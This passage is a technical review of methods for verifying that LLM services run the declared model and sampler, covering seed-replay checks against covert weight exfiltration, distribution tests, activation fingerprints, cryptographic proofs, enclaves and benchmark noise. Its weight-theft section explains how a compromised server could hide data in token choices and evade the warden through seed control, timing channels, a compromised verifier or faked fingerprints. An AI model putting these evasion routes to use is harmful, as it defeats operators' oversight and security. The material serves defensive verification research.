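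Watermark designers usually want the mark to survive editing. Golowich and Moitra (2024), for example, set out to design undetectable watermarks that remain after someone inserts, replaces or deletes a constant fraction of the text. Replay needs the opposite property, and Rinberg and colleagues compare it to an extremely fragile watermark that honest text carries automatically and that any deviation should break.

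### A game between a server and a warden

Rinberg and colleagues study weight theft as a game in which a compromised server and an accomplice outside the data centre play against a warden who checks outgoing answers. The game starts with a seed and a string of random bits, which stand for the weights because weights are also hard to compress. The server sees the seed and the bits and writes an answer. If the warden flags the answer, the attackers lose. Otherwise, the accomplice reads it and tries to recover the bits. The attackers win only if every bit is right.

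The attackers can share any plan or secret beforehand. In the version that is harder for the defender, the accomplice also knows the seed. A warden is secure if it rarely flags honest answers and the attackers do little better than guessing.

With the seed fixed, an honest server can produce a different token only when rounding changes a close choice between tokens, which is called valid nondeterminism. If the other assumptions hold, an attacker can hide information only in these close choices.

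To measure the room for hidden messages, they sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers in a tree that branched wherever the texts diverged. About 95% of the points in the tree had one continuation, 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on their own vLLM server, 99.8% of the points had only one. The room for hidden messages therefore depends heavily on how the provider runs the model.

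### Counting the answers a warden would accept

The paper's most general bound, Theorem 5.1, depends on how many answers could pass the check. If the warden would accept only M different answers for a given prompt and seed, sending one of them can convey at most log₂ M bits.

Suppose the warden accepts an answer of ℓ tokens only if an honest server would produce it with a probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ), where τ is a threshold in bits per token. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) answers can qualify. The attacker can therefore send at most τ bits per token, and the chance of delivering n random bits correctly is at most

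2^(ℓτ) / 2ⁿ

With a threshold of 0.08 bits per token, the warden would accept at most 2⁴⁰ different answers of 500 tokens. Attackers trying to send 50 bits in one answer would therefore succeed at most once in about 1,000 attempts, whatever hiding method they used.

The theorem gives much less assurance about false alarms. Its upper limit on the false positive rate is

(V / 2^τ)^ℓ

where V is the size of the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens, this limit is above 100% unless τ is at least about 17 bits per token, and a warden that lenient would accept almost anything. Only experiments can show whether a useful threshold leaves honest answers alone.

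The limits are tighter if the accomplice doesn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that rounding leaves a choice at about 2% of tokens, usually between two candidates. If the attacker can use only those choices, the limit is about 0.02 bits per token. This estimate holds only if the seed is long, the random numbers depend on the tokens already chosen, and the attacker can search only a limited number of alternatives.

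Another theorem covers a server that must commit to each token before it receives the random numbers for the next. This theorem should give the strongest limit, but with the same 2% estimate, its printed formula gives a much weaker one of 0.86 bits per token. The formula appears to count every forced token as wrong for the attacker's message, although a forced choice between two tokens would be right half the time. Correcting this gives about 0.0003 bits per token.

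### How much room the experiments found

Rinberg and colleagues tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used vLLM to generate answers to 500 chat prompts, with up to 500 tokens per answer. At each position, they counted how many tokens the verifier would accept and took the base-2 logarithm to get the largest number of bits the choice of token could carry.

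The replay score described earlier gave about 0.1% of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B the worst possible score, tied with a large number of very unlikely tokens. A threshold low enough to accept those honest tokens would have accepted almost any token. The researchers therefore added a second check, based on how highly the model ranked the token before sampling.

In the paper's main result, a token that fails the replay score counts as suspicious if it is among the model's eight most likely choices and dangerous otherwise. A suspicious token can carry at most three bits because there are only eight candidates. The analysis covers only settings that marked fewer than 0.5% of tokens as suspicious.

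For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the paper reports that the check cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible, a slowdown of more than 200 times. It shows the other models' results as curves and notes that attackers could typically send slightly more through smaller models at the same false positive rate. In a separate test on three of the models with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, the check became slightly less effective as the prompts got longer.

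The paper gives two figures for the false positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags as dangerous. The rate is below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the introduction. If errors were independent, a 500-token honest answer would have a 99% chance of containing at least one false alarm at the higher rate and a 5% chance at the lower one.

One of the paper's formulas is evidence for the lower rate. It assumes that a dangerous token can carry as much information as a free choice from the whole vocabulary. If 1% of tokens were dangerous, they alone would leak 1% of the maximum, twice the reported limit. But an appendix's description of the calculation omits those tokens, so it's unclear from the full text which rate applies.

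Even at the lower rate, a busy service would produce too many false alarms for the operator to treat each one as an attack. The operator has to decide how many flagged tokens to tolerate from one customer or machine, and the researchers deliberately don't recommend a rule. An attacker could use the tolerated tokens to hide additional data, which the theorem doesn't count.

The experiments also measured ordinary conversations, in which no attacker chose the prompts. An accomplice could look for prompts that produce many close choices, and Rinberg and colleagues say it is still an open question how much a server could hide in the responses to such prompts.

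To further reduce the room for hidden information, the researchers suggest that when several tokens are plausible, the server should choose among them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. If inference were exactly reproducible, so that every honest run gave identical tokens, the warden could accept only one answer for each prompt and seed, and the choice of tokens would carry no information.

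### What a 200-fold slowdown means

The paper's introduction says that, on a service with "1000Gb" of traffic a day, the check would extend the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. Gb normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is 125 gigabytes, so sending the model would take eight days even without the check. The one-day figure is correct if "Gb" here means gigabytes, and another calculation in the paper assumes one terabyte of text a day.

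The example also assumes that every byte of traffic can carry a byte of the weights, which even an attacker sending gibberish couldn't quite achieve. The table below assumes one terabyte of text a day at four bytes per token, or 250 billion tokens, and shows how long the theft would take if the attacker used all of them.

| What the attacker can send | Bits per token | Time to leak 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
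| Any tokens at all | 16 | 2 days |
| Text with normal statistics, at Llama-3.1-8B's rate | 0.72 | 44 days |
| Text that passes the check, at Qwen3-30B-A3B's limit | 0.08 | 400 days |
| Text that passes when the accomplice lacks the seed | 0.02 | 1,600 days |

The researchers' baseline is 16 bits, and 0.08 bits is 0.5% of that, a 200-fold slowdown. Against an attacker who was already keeping the text natural, replay would slow the theft by a factor of about nine. This comparison is rough because it combines results from two models, but it shows how much the 200-fold figure depends on a baseline of unrestricted output, which even a simple check would detect.

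The extra time still helps defenders. Rinberg and colleagues say that many data-centre operators respond to incidents within hours or days, so they would have a better chance of stopping a slow leak. A leak that takes months or years may also deliver a model that is already out of date.

A slower leak protects model weights because they are so large, but it does little to protect small secrets. The researchers describe an attacker who has already copied an encrypted backup of the model and needs only the key. At 0.08 bits per token, a 256-bit key would fit in 3,200 tokens, or about seven answers of 500 tokens each.

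### Logs and secret selection

The verifier doesn't have to replay every answer if the attacker can't predict which ones will be checked. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. At an average of two kilobytes per answer, one terabyte of text contains 500 million answers, so even the larger sample would be a tiny share of a day's traffic.

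Suppose an attacker sent unrestricted tokens in 1% of the answers. Under the assumptions in the table, the theft would take about 200 days, but the verifier would probably find an altered answer after checking a few hundred.

An operator who wants to block a hidden message has to hold each answer until the replay check finishes. If the operator sends answers first, the check can only detect a leak afterwards, and a very fast theft might finish before anyone responds.

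The log must also contain the text the customer actually received, because a compromised server could otherwise send one answer and record a different, honest one. Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume an append-only log of every input, output and seed, and suggest cryptographic hashes to reveal later changes. Hashes can't show that the original entry was accurate, so the attacker must not control the system that writes the log. The operator should also block any outgoing message that doesn't correspond to a customer's request.

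### Trusting the verifier and the seed

All the bounds assume that the verifier has not been compromised. An attacker who can take over the inference server might take over the verifier too, especially if both run the same software. The researchers suggest isolating the verifier, keeping its code simple, and having independent teams run several copies. The verifier doesn't need to be as fast as the inference server, so it can use more secure hardware. Because the verifier also holds a copy of the weights, the operator should restrict what it can send out.

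The attacker must not control the seed. Each seed can produce a different answer, and any of these answers will pass replay if the log contains the seed that produced it. A server that could choose among 1,024 seeds could therefore convey up to 10 bits per answer without causing a mismatch. Restarting a request until a convenient seed came up would have the same effect, so the system has to limit and record retries.

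The paper is inconsistent about this assumption. Its main threat model lets outside attackers choose seeds, temperature and other sampling settings, but its appendix says that the adversary can't choose the seed or use those settings to influence the random numbers. Theorem 5.1 allows the accomplice to know the seed, which is different from choosing it.

A possible solution is to combine the submitted seed with a secret random key using a cryptographic hash. Customers could still choose a seed, but they couldn't predict the random draws or search in advance for useful seed and prompt combinations. A trusted system outside the inference server would have to hold the key. The verifier would need the same key to replay the answer, and customers could no longer reproduce the draws themselves.

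The bounds also cover only information in the tokens. A compromised server could instead hide data in the timing of its messages, and the text would still pass replay. Rinberg and colleagues assume no such side channels exist, so an operator who relies on their bounds has to control message timing and size separately.

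## What can be checked without the seed, or without the weights?

Many customers can't use seed replay because they lack the weights, the seeds or the exact sampling rule. Other methods require less. An auditor can statistically compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy, ask the provider for a small record of what the network computed, or rely on a mathematical proof or a signed report from the hardware. These methods differ most in how much they reveal about the sampler.

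### Testing whether two services answer alike

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether a service's answers come from the same distribution as those of a trusted reference. The auditor sends both the same prompts, collects several answers to each, and measures the gap with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = similarity within the reference's answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

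Each term is the average similarity over pairs of answers to the same prompt, where similarity is the number of positions at which both answers have the same token. If the two services behave alike, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero, apart from chance.

In the four-token example, suppose every answer is one token long and the service samples at temperature 2 instead of 1. Two reference answers match with probability 0.3945, two of the service's answers with probability 0.3109, and one of each with probability 0.3430, so the MMD is about 0.019. Small sets of answers also differ by chance, so the auditor has to know how large an MMD chance alone usually produces. Gao and colleagues calculated the MMD for 1,000 pairs of sets that both came from the reference, and flagged a service if its MMD was larger than 95% of those.

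The test was tried on five models with known changes, using 25 Wikipedia prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. Its median power, meaning the share of trials in which it flagged an altered model, was 77.4% for quantization and watermarking. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It flagged a model more than half the time after only 42 steps of fine-tuning, and it always detected a swap to a different model unless both came from the Llama family.

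A user can test a service by comparing its answers with trusted ones, without the seed, the weights or the provider's help. The trusted answers can come from the model developer's own service, or from the same service at an earlier date. Comparing repeated answers can also expose faults that leave each answer plausible. For example, a vLLM routine for AMD chips applied the same noise to every request in a batch, which would make the service's answers match one another more often than the trusted answers do.

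But repetition also makes the audit easy to recognise. A provider that sees the same prompt ten times could use the correct model for those requests only. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the service once. They send the same prompt 100 times to their own copy of the model and check whether the service's answer looks typical of those 100 answers.

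To compare answers, the method scores each one by the average logarithm of the ranks the trusted model gave its tokens. In the four-token example, A ranks first and contributes ln 1 = 0, while B ranks second and contributes ln 2 = 0.69, so the answer "A, B, A" scores 0.23. A degraded model tends to choose lower-ranked tokens, which raises the score.

The test then finds where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores:

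r = (number of lower scores + U × number of equal scores) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 60 reference answers score lower and ten score the same, r lies between 0.6 and 0.7. When the service runs the right model, the values of r from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the n values, sorted from smallest to largest, depart from even spacing:

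ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

The auditor flags the service if a correct one would produce a value this large less than 5% of the time. With 100 prompts, an audit requires 100 paid requests and 10,000 answers from the local copy. Unlike Gao and colleagues' test, this test requires the weights, because the auditor needs the model's logits to rank the tokens.

### Why small changes escape these tests

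Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests on services that used a quantized model for some of their requests. They varied that share from 0% to 100% and scored each test by the proportion of trials it flagged, averaged across the shares. A perfect test would score close to 1, and a test that flagged 5% of services at random would score 0.05. In each cell below, the first number is for the rank-based test and the second is for MMD.

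| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.392 / 0.214 | 0.049 / 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.642 / 0.625 | 0.132 / 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.586 / 0.500 | 0.049 / 0.090 |

For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the rank-based test did no better than random flagging. It did much better on larger changes, scoring at least 0.858 when the service added a hidden prompt designed to make the model ignore its safety training. The comparison somewhat favours the rank-based test because it used 10,000 reference answers in addition to the 100 requests to the service that each test used.

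Without the seed, small changes in token probabilities are hard to detect because sampling is random. An auditor would need nearly 10,000 samples from each service to distinguish a token probability of 45.9% from one of 43.9%, with the usual 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Combining many prompts and positions reduces the number of answers required, but each position adds its own noise. Seed replay avoids this problem because the verifier knows the random draw and can remove its effect.

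The choice of statistic also limits what each test can find. The MMD compares how often each token appears at each position, so it misses a change that affects only which tokens appear together. The rank-based test reduces each answer to one number, and many answers share the same number. Zhu and colleagues have not tried this test against a provider that knows how it works. Both tests pass a keyed sampler that preserves the model's probabilities, as the previous section explained.

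### Measured differences between commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses where a customer can reach a particular model) at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, spending less than a dollar on each audit. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published weights, and 11 of the 31 failed.

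Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Amazon's failed several. The distance between Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B and the original was about 0.03, roughly the same as the distance between Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sample answers suggest that Perplexity's version gave less varied text. A temperature lower than requested could cause this, but so could other changes, so the result doesn't show whether the weights or the sampler differed.

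Together AI was one of only two providers that disclosed a change of this kind, in its case quantization, yet its endpoints passed every test. Either the tested endpoints used unquantized weights or the test missed the difference. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that the researchers did not share their results with any provider before publication.

Zhu and colleagues later repeated both tests 500 times on a few commercial endpoints. The rank-based test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. The result for Gemma-2-9B at Nebius is unresolved because the test flagged the model in 31% of trials, below the 50% they required before calling a difference significant but well above the 6% for a genuine copy of the model on another type of GPU.

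On Mistral-7B at Hugging Face, MMD flagged every trial, while the rank-based test flagged 19%. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged 21%. Legitimate hardware differences also raised the false-alarm rate. When the researchers moved Llama to a different GPU, MMD flagged it in 14% of trials, although the test's nominal rate was 5%.

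Model developers can run simpler comparisons. Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight model Kimi K2, checked how consistently other companies' versions made tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to outside programs. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61 to 72% similarity to the reference. A customer who builds on tool calls would notice a gap that large. But the comparison uses coarse statistics, so it can't show whether the weights, the prompt format, the grammar mask or something else caused the gap.

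*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to offer access to official models. The researchers had no weights for closed models such as GPT-5, so they used answers from the official service as the reference. They applied Gao and colleagues' test to eight model configurations from three resellers. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The researchers caution that passing the test does not certify faithful service, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

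### Recording the network's internal values

A cooperative provider can give the auditor much stronger evidence from each token. As a network processes text, it produces lists of intermediate numbers called activations, and it computes the logits from the last list, the hidden state. If the provider records a small fingerprint of the hidden state, a verifier with the weights can run the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and compare the result with the fingerprint, without either party needing the seed.

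*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the hidden state once every 32 tokens. Large values work well because rounding disturbs them less. Many BF16 errors arise when two nearly equal numbers cancel, leaving a value close to zero that can vary greatly from run to run.

The verifier needs to know each value and its position in the list. Storing both would take six bytes per value, so TOPLOC encodes them in a polynomial. Suppose the value at position 5 is 3 and the value at position 9 is 7. Both points lie on the line y = x − 2, so the provider can store the line's two coefficients. A verifier who finds a large value at position 5 puts 5 into the polynomial and gets 3. With 128 values, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. TOPLOC uses integer arithmetic modulo a number, which avoids rounding, and stores the modulus in two more bytes.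 The total is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full hidden states.

The verifier then compares the recovered values with its own. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree. Across different GPUs and attention kernels, no honest run had more than 28 mismatched exponents. Using the wrong model produced at least 125 mismatches, and adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67.

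Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy for TOPLOC, but they chose their thresholds after examining the errors in the same experiments, so the figure doesn't come from an independent test. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and BF16 inference and did not test compressed caches. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization.

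Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Activation-DiFR, uses random projection. The provider and verifier generate the same table of random weights and use it to condense the hidden state into a few numbers, each a weighted sum of the whole list. For a hidden state a and a table P, the fingerprint is

f = P · a

and the score is the straight-line distance between the provider's fingerprint and the verifier's. A mathematical result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma explains why this works. Random projection shrinks the distances between lists by roughly the same factor, so two hidden states that were far apart usually remain far apart compared with two that were close. Condensing 4,096 numbers to eight, for example, reduces the squared distance to about 1/512 of its original size on average, whether rounding or quantization caused it.

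Fingerprints need far fewer tokens than seed replay because they provide evidence even when the provider and verifier choose the same token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with 4-bit weights, Activation-DiFR reached an AUC of 0.9997 with two tokens, while seed replay needed about 300 for a similar AUC. With thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches, Activation-DiFR scored 0.985 with two tokens, catching about 97% of faulty batches on average. Detecting an 8-bit cache under the same limit took about 16 tokens.

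The fingerprints can also be very small. The next table shows how many bytes per token each method needed to detect an 8-bit cache with a restricted AUC of at least 0.999, using groups of 32 tokens.

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, same type of GPU | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type of GPU | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

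These figures are based on one byte per recorded number, but TOPLOC's published format uses two, so the actual size could be larger. A mismatch between GPUs increased the size far more than the choice of method did.

### Why a matching fingerprint says little about the sampler

A fingerprint depends only on the text and the weights. Someone could write an answer by hand, run it through the correct model and get a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore distinguish between showing that the model could have produced these internal values for the text and showing that the model generated the text. The altered sampler that subtracts 0.2 from A's logit would pass the fingerprint check every time, because it changes the logit after the network has computed it.

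Their results confirm this. When they used the wrong seed or raised the temperature to 1.1, Activation-DiFR's restricted score stayed at about 0.51, and collecting more tokens didn't help. The unrestricted scores were higher, at 0.85 to 0.88, but the researchers attribute results of this kind to hardware differences within their pool of honest runs.

Ong and colleagues describe how a provider could exploit the gap by generating the answer with a small model, then running the finished text through the large model once to get the fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider would have no incentive to do this, because it would still have to run the correct model and pay for the same computation. But they also estimate that a prefill pass processes text three to five times as fast as generation. If the small model cost 30% as much to run as the large one, the provider would still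 save money, because generating the answer and faking the fingerprints would cost roughly 50 to 63% as much as honest service.

An auditor therefore needs a separate check on the choice of tokens. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model partly on computers its developers did not control, describes validators that use TOPLOC to check the computation and check the sampling and the data separately. The validators choose batches at random, and they can audit an answer up to 100 times as fast as it was generated.

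### What a cryptographic proof covers

A cryptographic proof lets someone confirm the result of a calculation without repeating it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then proves that the committed model produces a particular output from a particular input. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret, so even customers of a closed model could check the proof. The commitment doesn't establish that the weights are good or that they belong to the advertised model. Someone the customer trusts still has to confirm that the committed model is the advertised one, for example by evaluating it.

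Most proof systems require developers to rewrite the network as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. Ong and colleagues point out that this can reduce the model's quality and prevents the use of fast engines such as vLLM. The proof also covers only the rewritten arithmetic. If a provider generated text on an ordinary server and proved it afterwards, rounding could make the circuit produce a different token from the server's when two candidates were nearly tied.

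Some proofs cover the model's computation but not the sampling step. *NanoZK* (2026) aims to detect providers that substitute a cheaper model or return false results, but it defines the model's output as the logits from the final layer. A customer who received all the logits could apply a seeded sampler and check the token, but publishing them would expose the information about the model described earlier. A provider that keeps its logits private therefore has to prove the sampling step as well, which is possible in principle because a sampler with a fixed seed is deterministic.

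*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, recomputes the logits inside the proof. The provider can change a hidden prompt or a "sampling-key" by committing to a new configuration, without committing to the weights again. The key suggests that the proof covers the random draw, but it does not show whether the proof also covers filters, penalties and grammar masks. The design stores about 32 bytes of encoded data for each parameter, 16 times the size of the weights in BF16.

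### How fast proofs have become

zkLLM, an early proof system for language models from 2024, is the usual example of why proofs are impractical. Ong and colleagues report that it took 986 seconds to generate a proof for Llama-2-13B and 803 seconds to check it. They multiplied both times by 2,000 and concluded that a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days to prove and 18 days to check.

Other measurements suggest that this calculation is wrong by a large factor. Karvonen and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as proving time and the 986 seconds as commitment time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) supports their reading. It reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to generate a proof for Llama-2-7B but only 2.36 seconds to check it. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time for the 13-billion-parameter model at 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second)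 per parameter and token. At that rate, a pass over 2,048 tokens would take 804 seconds. The published 803 seconds therefore probably already covers about 2,000 tokens, and proving an answer of that length would take about 13 minutes plus the time for the commitment.

Proofs have since become much faster. *Sable* takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token for Qwen2.5-32B, or 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. Part of the speedup comes from a GPU with 3.5 times as many cores, and *Sable* doesn't hide the weights. Another system, FlashProve, does include zero knowledge, and according to *Sable* it takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter per token on a large mixture-of-experts model.

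Proving at these rates is still far slower than running the model. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. At the peak speed that Gond and colleagues measured for NVIDIA's library on an H100, those two operations take about 0.004 picoseconds, so proving an answer takes very roughly 130 to 200 times as long as recomputing it in a prefill pass. A provider could do this much more easily for selected answers, such as those in a legal dispute, than for all its traffic.

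The time needed to produce a proof depends heavily on the hardware and the length of the text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used 32 CPU threads and needed an average of 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens from the small version of GPT-2, and 526 seconds for the large version. Much of that time doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens made the proofs take only about 1.8 times as long, so scaling up the time for a short proof in proportion to length would greatly overestimate the time for a long one.

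*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that saves time by checking only part of the calculation. The provider commits to all the network's intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network. The customer checks them in about 12 milliseconds. The proof discloses some of the weights and is larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes. It also gives weaker assurance than a proof of the whole calculation, because an error away from the chosen path could go unnoticed.

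### What trusted hardware can attest

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the loaded code and signs the hash, called a measurement, with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Checking this signed measurement is called attestation. A customer who knows the measurement of the approved software can confirm, without having the weights, that the machine loaded that software.

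EigenAI, the service that settles disputes by rerunning requests, uses enclaves mainly to keep customers' data private. Alves and colleagues divide the decryption key among several parties, who release their shares only to an enclave with the approved measurement, where the verifiers rerun the request. The operator that produced the original answer may include an attestation report with its receipt but doesn't have to. The evidence that the answer is correct is that the rerun matches it byte for byte, while attestation shows that the verifiers ran the right code.

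In this system, the measurement covers the GPU's operating mode and the container, a package that holds the inference software and its libraries, so it covers the sampler if the sampler's code is in the container. It doesn't cover the temperature, the seed or the prompt, which arrive with each request. EigenAI links them to the answer by having the client sign the request and putting a hash of the request in the receipt. Without such a link, an operator could run approved code at the wrong temperature or with a seed it chose itself. Weights stored outside the container need their own hash.

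Identical code can still behave differently after it starts. On AMD chips, vLLM switches to another sampling routine when a library fails to load, and this would not change the measurement of the container. Attestation also can't show that approved code is correct. If Anthropic had attested its TPU servers in August 2025, the reports could have matched the approved build while the sampler was dropping the most likely token.

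The customer also has to trust the hardware. Someone who extracted the signing key from a chip could produce valid reports for code that never ran. Alves and colleagues consider an adversary who observes or disturbs an enclave to learn private data or influence the program without changing the measured code. They list attestation and code measurement among the defences against a compromised enclave, but these are weak protection if the enclave itself produces the false report. Rerunning a sample of answers on separate hardware would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect chip.

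### The methods side by side

The table compares what each method requires with what a successful check supports.

| Method | What the verifier needs | What a pass supports | Does it cover the sampler? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution tests | Answers from a trusted copy; also its logits for the rank-based test | The services' answers have similar statistics | Only changes large enough to affect the statistics | Hundreds of requests, often under $1 |
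| Activation fingerprints | Weights and the provider's fingerprints | The declared model's internal values fit the text | No | From under 1 to about 32 bytes per token, plus a prefill pass |
| Cryptographic proofs | A trusted commitment to the weights, and a proof | The committed model gives the stated output | Only if the proof includes it | About 0.5 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token in fast 2026 systems |
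| Trusted hardware | The approved measurement and trust in the manufacturer | A genuine machine loaded the approved code | If the measured code includes it and the report is tied to the settings and seed | Suitable hardware and a fixed software package |
| Seed replay | Weights, seed and exact sampling rule | The tokens fit the declared procedure, allowing for rounding | Yes | A prefill pass; thousands of tokens for subtle faults |

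## What should an audit of a language model control and record?

Besides checking whether a provider ran the declared model, an audit may measure how many problems the model solves or how often it refuses dangerous requests. These results depend on the sampler and the server as well as the model. An auditor who ignores decoding can blame the model for a fault in the serving software, or approve the model on one system when customers use another.

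### The same model on different engines

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five open-weight models with Hugging Face's Transformers and five other inference engines. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU the same, used greedy decoding, and sent one request at a time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of the GSM8K problems with Transformers but 61.9% with Ollama.

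Two of Ollama's defaults explain much of this gap. Ollama applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, and removing it raised the model's accuracy by 11.7 points. Such a penalty probably does the most harm in long calculations, where the model has to repeat numbers and symbols. Ollama also put an extra start-of-text marker before each prompt, and removing that raised accuracy by 7.4 points. The two gains add up to more than the original gap, so they probably overlap.

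Smaller differences came from caching and arithmetic. Turning off Ollama's prefix cache raised the same model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 3.5 points, while turning off llama.cpp's lowered it by 0.5 points. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the first change amounts to seven questions and the second to one. Pape and colleagues found no optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores.

The choice of engine can also reverse a ranking. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B answered five more questions correctly than the DeepSeek model when both ran on Transformers, and one fewer when both ran on LMDeploy. Neither lead is good evidence about which model is better, because a score near 35% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

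Readers of published results often can't tell whether this has happened. Pape and colleagues used a language model and some manual checks to find 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open-weight models locally. Only 3,860 of them (43%) linked to a GitHub repository that listed the software it needed. Of the 2,257 papers that offered no code, 36% named the engine.

### Why a benchmark misses a small fault

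If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. A service with no fault would score between roughly 76.5% and 83.5% on 95% of such tests. A fault that made one answer in 80 useless would lower the true score by one point, which is too small a loss to detect in a single result.

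Comparing two services on separate sets of questions is even harder, because both scores contain chance error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss, with the usual 5% rate of false alarms, an auditor would need about 25,600 questions for each service.

Giving both services the same questions makes the comparison more precise, since a hard question tends to be hard for both. Suppose the faulty service fails 12 questions that the other answers correctly, and correctly answers seven that the other fails. The net loss is five questions out of 500, or one point, with a standard error of √19 / 500, or 0.87 points. That is half the error of a single score but still too large to establish a fault. The comparison requires a result for every question, which is why Pape and colleagues recommend publishing the individual results as well as the average.

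Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, repeats a warning from Evan Miller, who has written on the statistics of model evaluations, that it may only move the variation elsewhere or bias the result. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which gives the chances a variance of 1/12. If an auditor samples each of 500 questions many times, the standard error of the average score approaches 1.3 percentage points. At temperature zero, the model always gives the more likely answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. The variance rises to 1/4 and the standard error to 2.2 points, and repeating the test doesn't reduce that error.

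Greedy decoding can also change the average. A model whose average chance of being right is 2/3 may score 3/4 at temperature zero. *GYROval* presents the two effects as one example, but they must come from different examples, because a right-or-wrong result with an average of 3/4 has a variance of 3/16.

### How much repeated runs differ

The variation is larger in tests of agents, where a model uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each model with two scaffolds (programs that give a model its tools and return the results) and at two temperatures, and repeated every configuration ten times.

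The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One configuration of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero scored between 19.8% and 25.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Two runs chosen at random from this configuration would differ less, by about two points on average. A developer who ran each version of an agent once could easily mistake a two-point difference for progress.

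Temperature zero did not make the runs more alike, and it made one model much worse. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero. For Devstral-2, the two settings differed by only 0.3 points, well within the noise. An audit of dangerous capabilities that used only greedy decoding could therefore seriously underestimate what a user could get a model to do.

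An average success rate also doesn't show how reliable an agent is. In another configuration, DeepSWE-preview succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts. The researchers estimate that it would solve 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. The 52.9% figure matters for assessing misuse, because an attacker can keep trying, while the 15.5% figure matters to a company that needs the agent to work every time.

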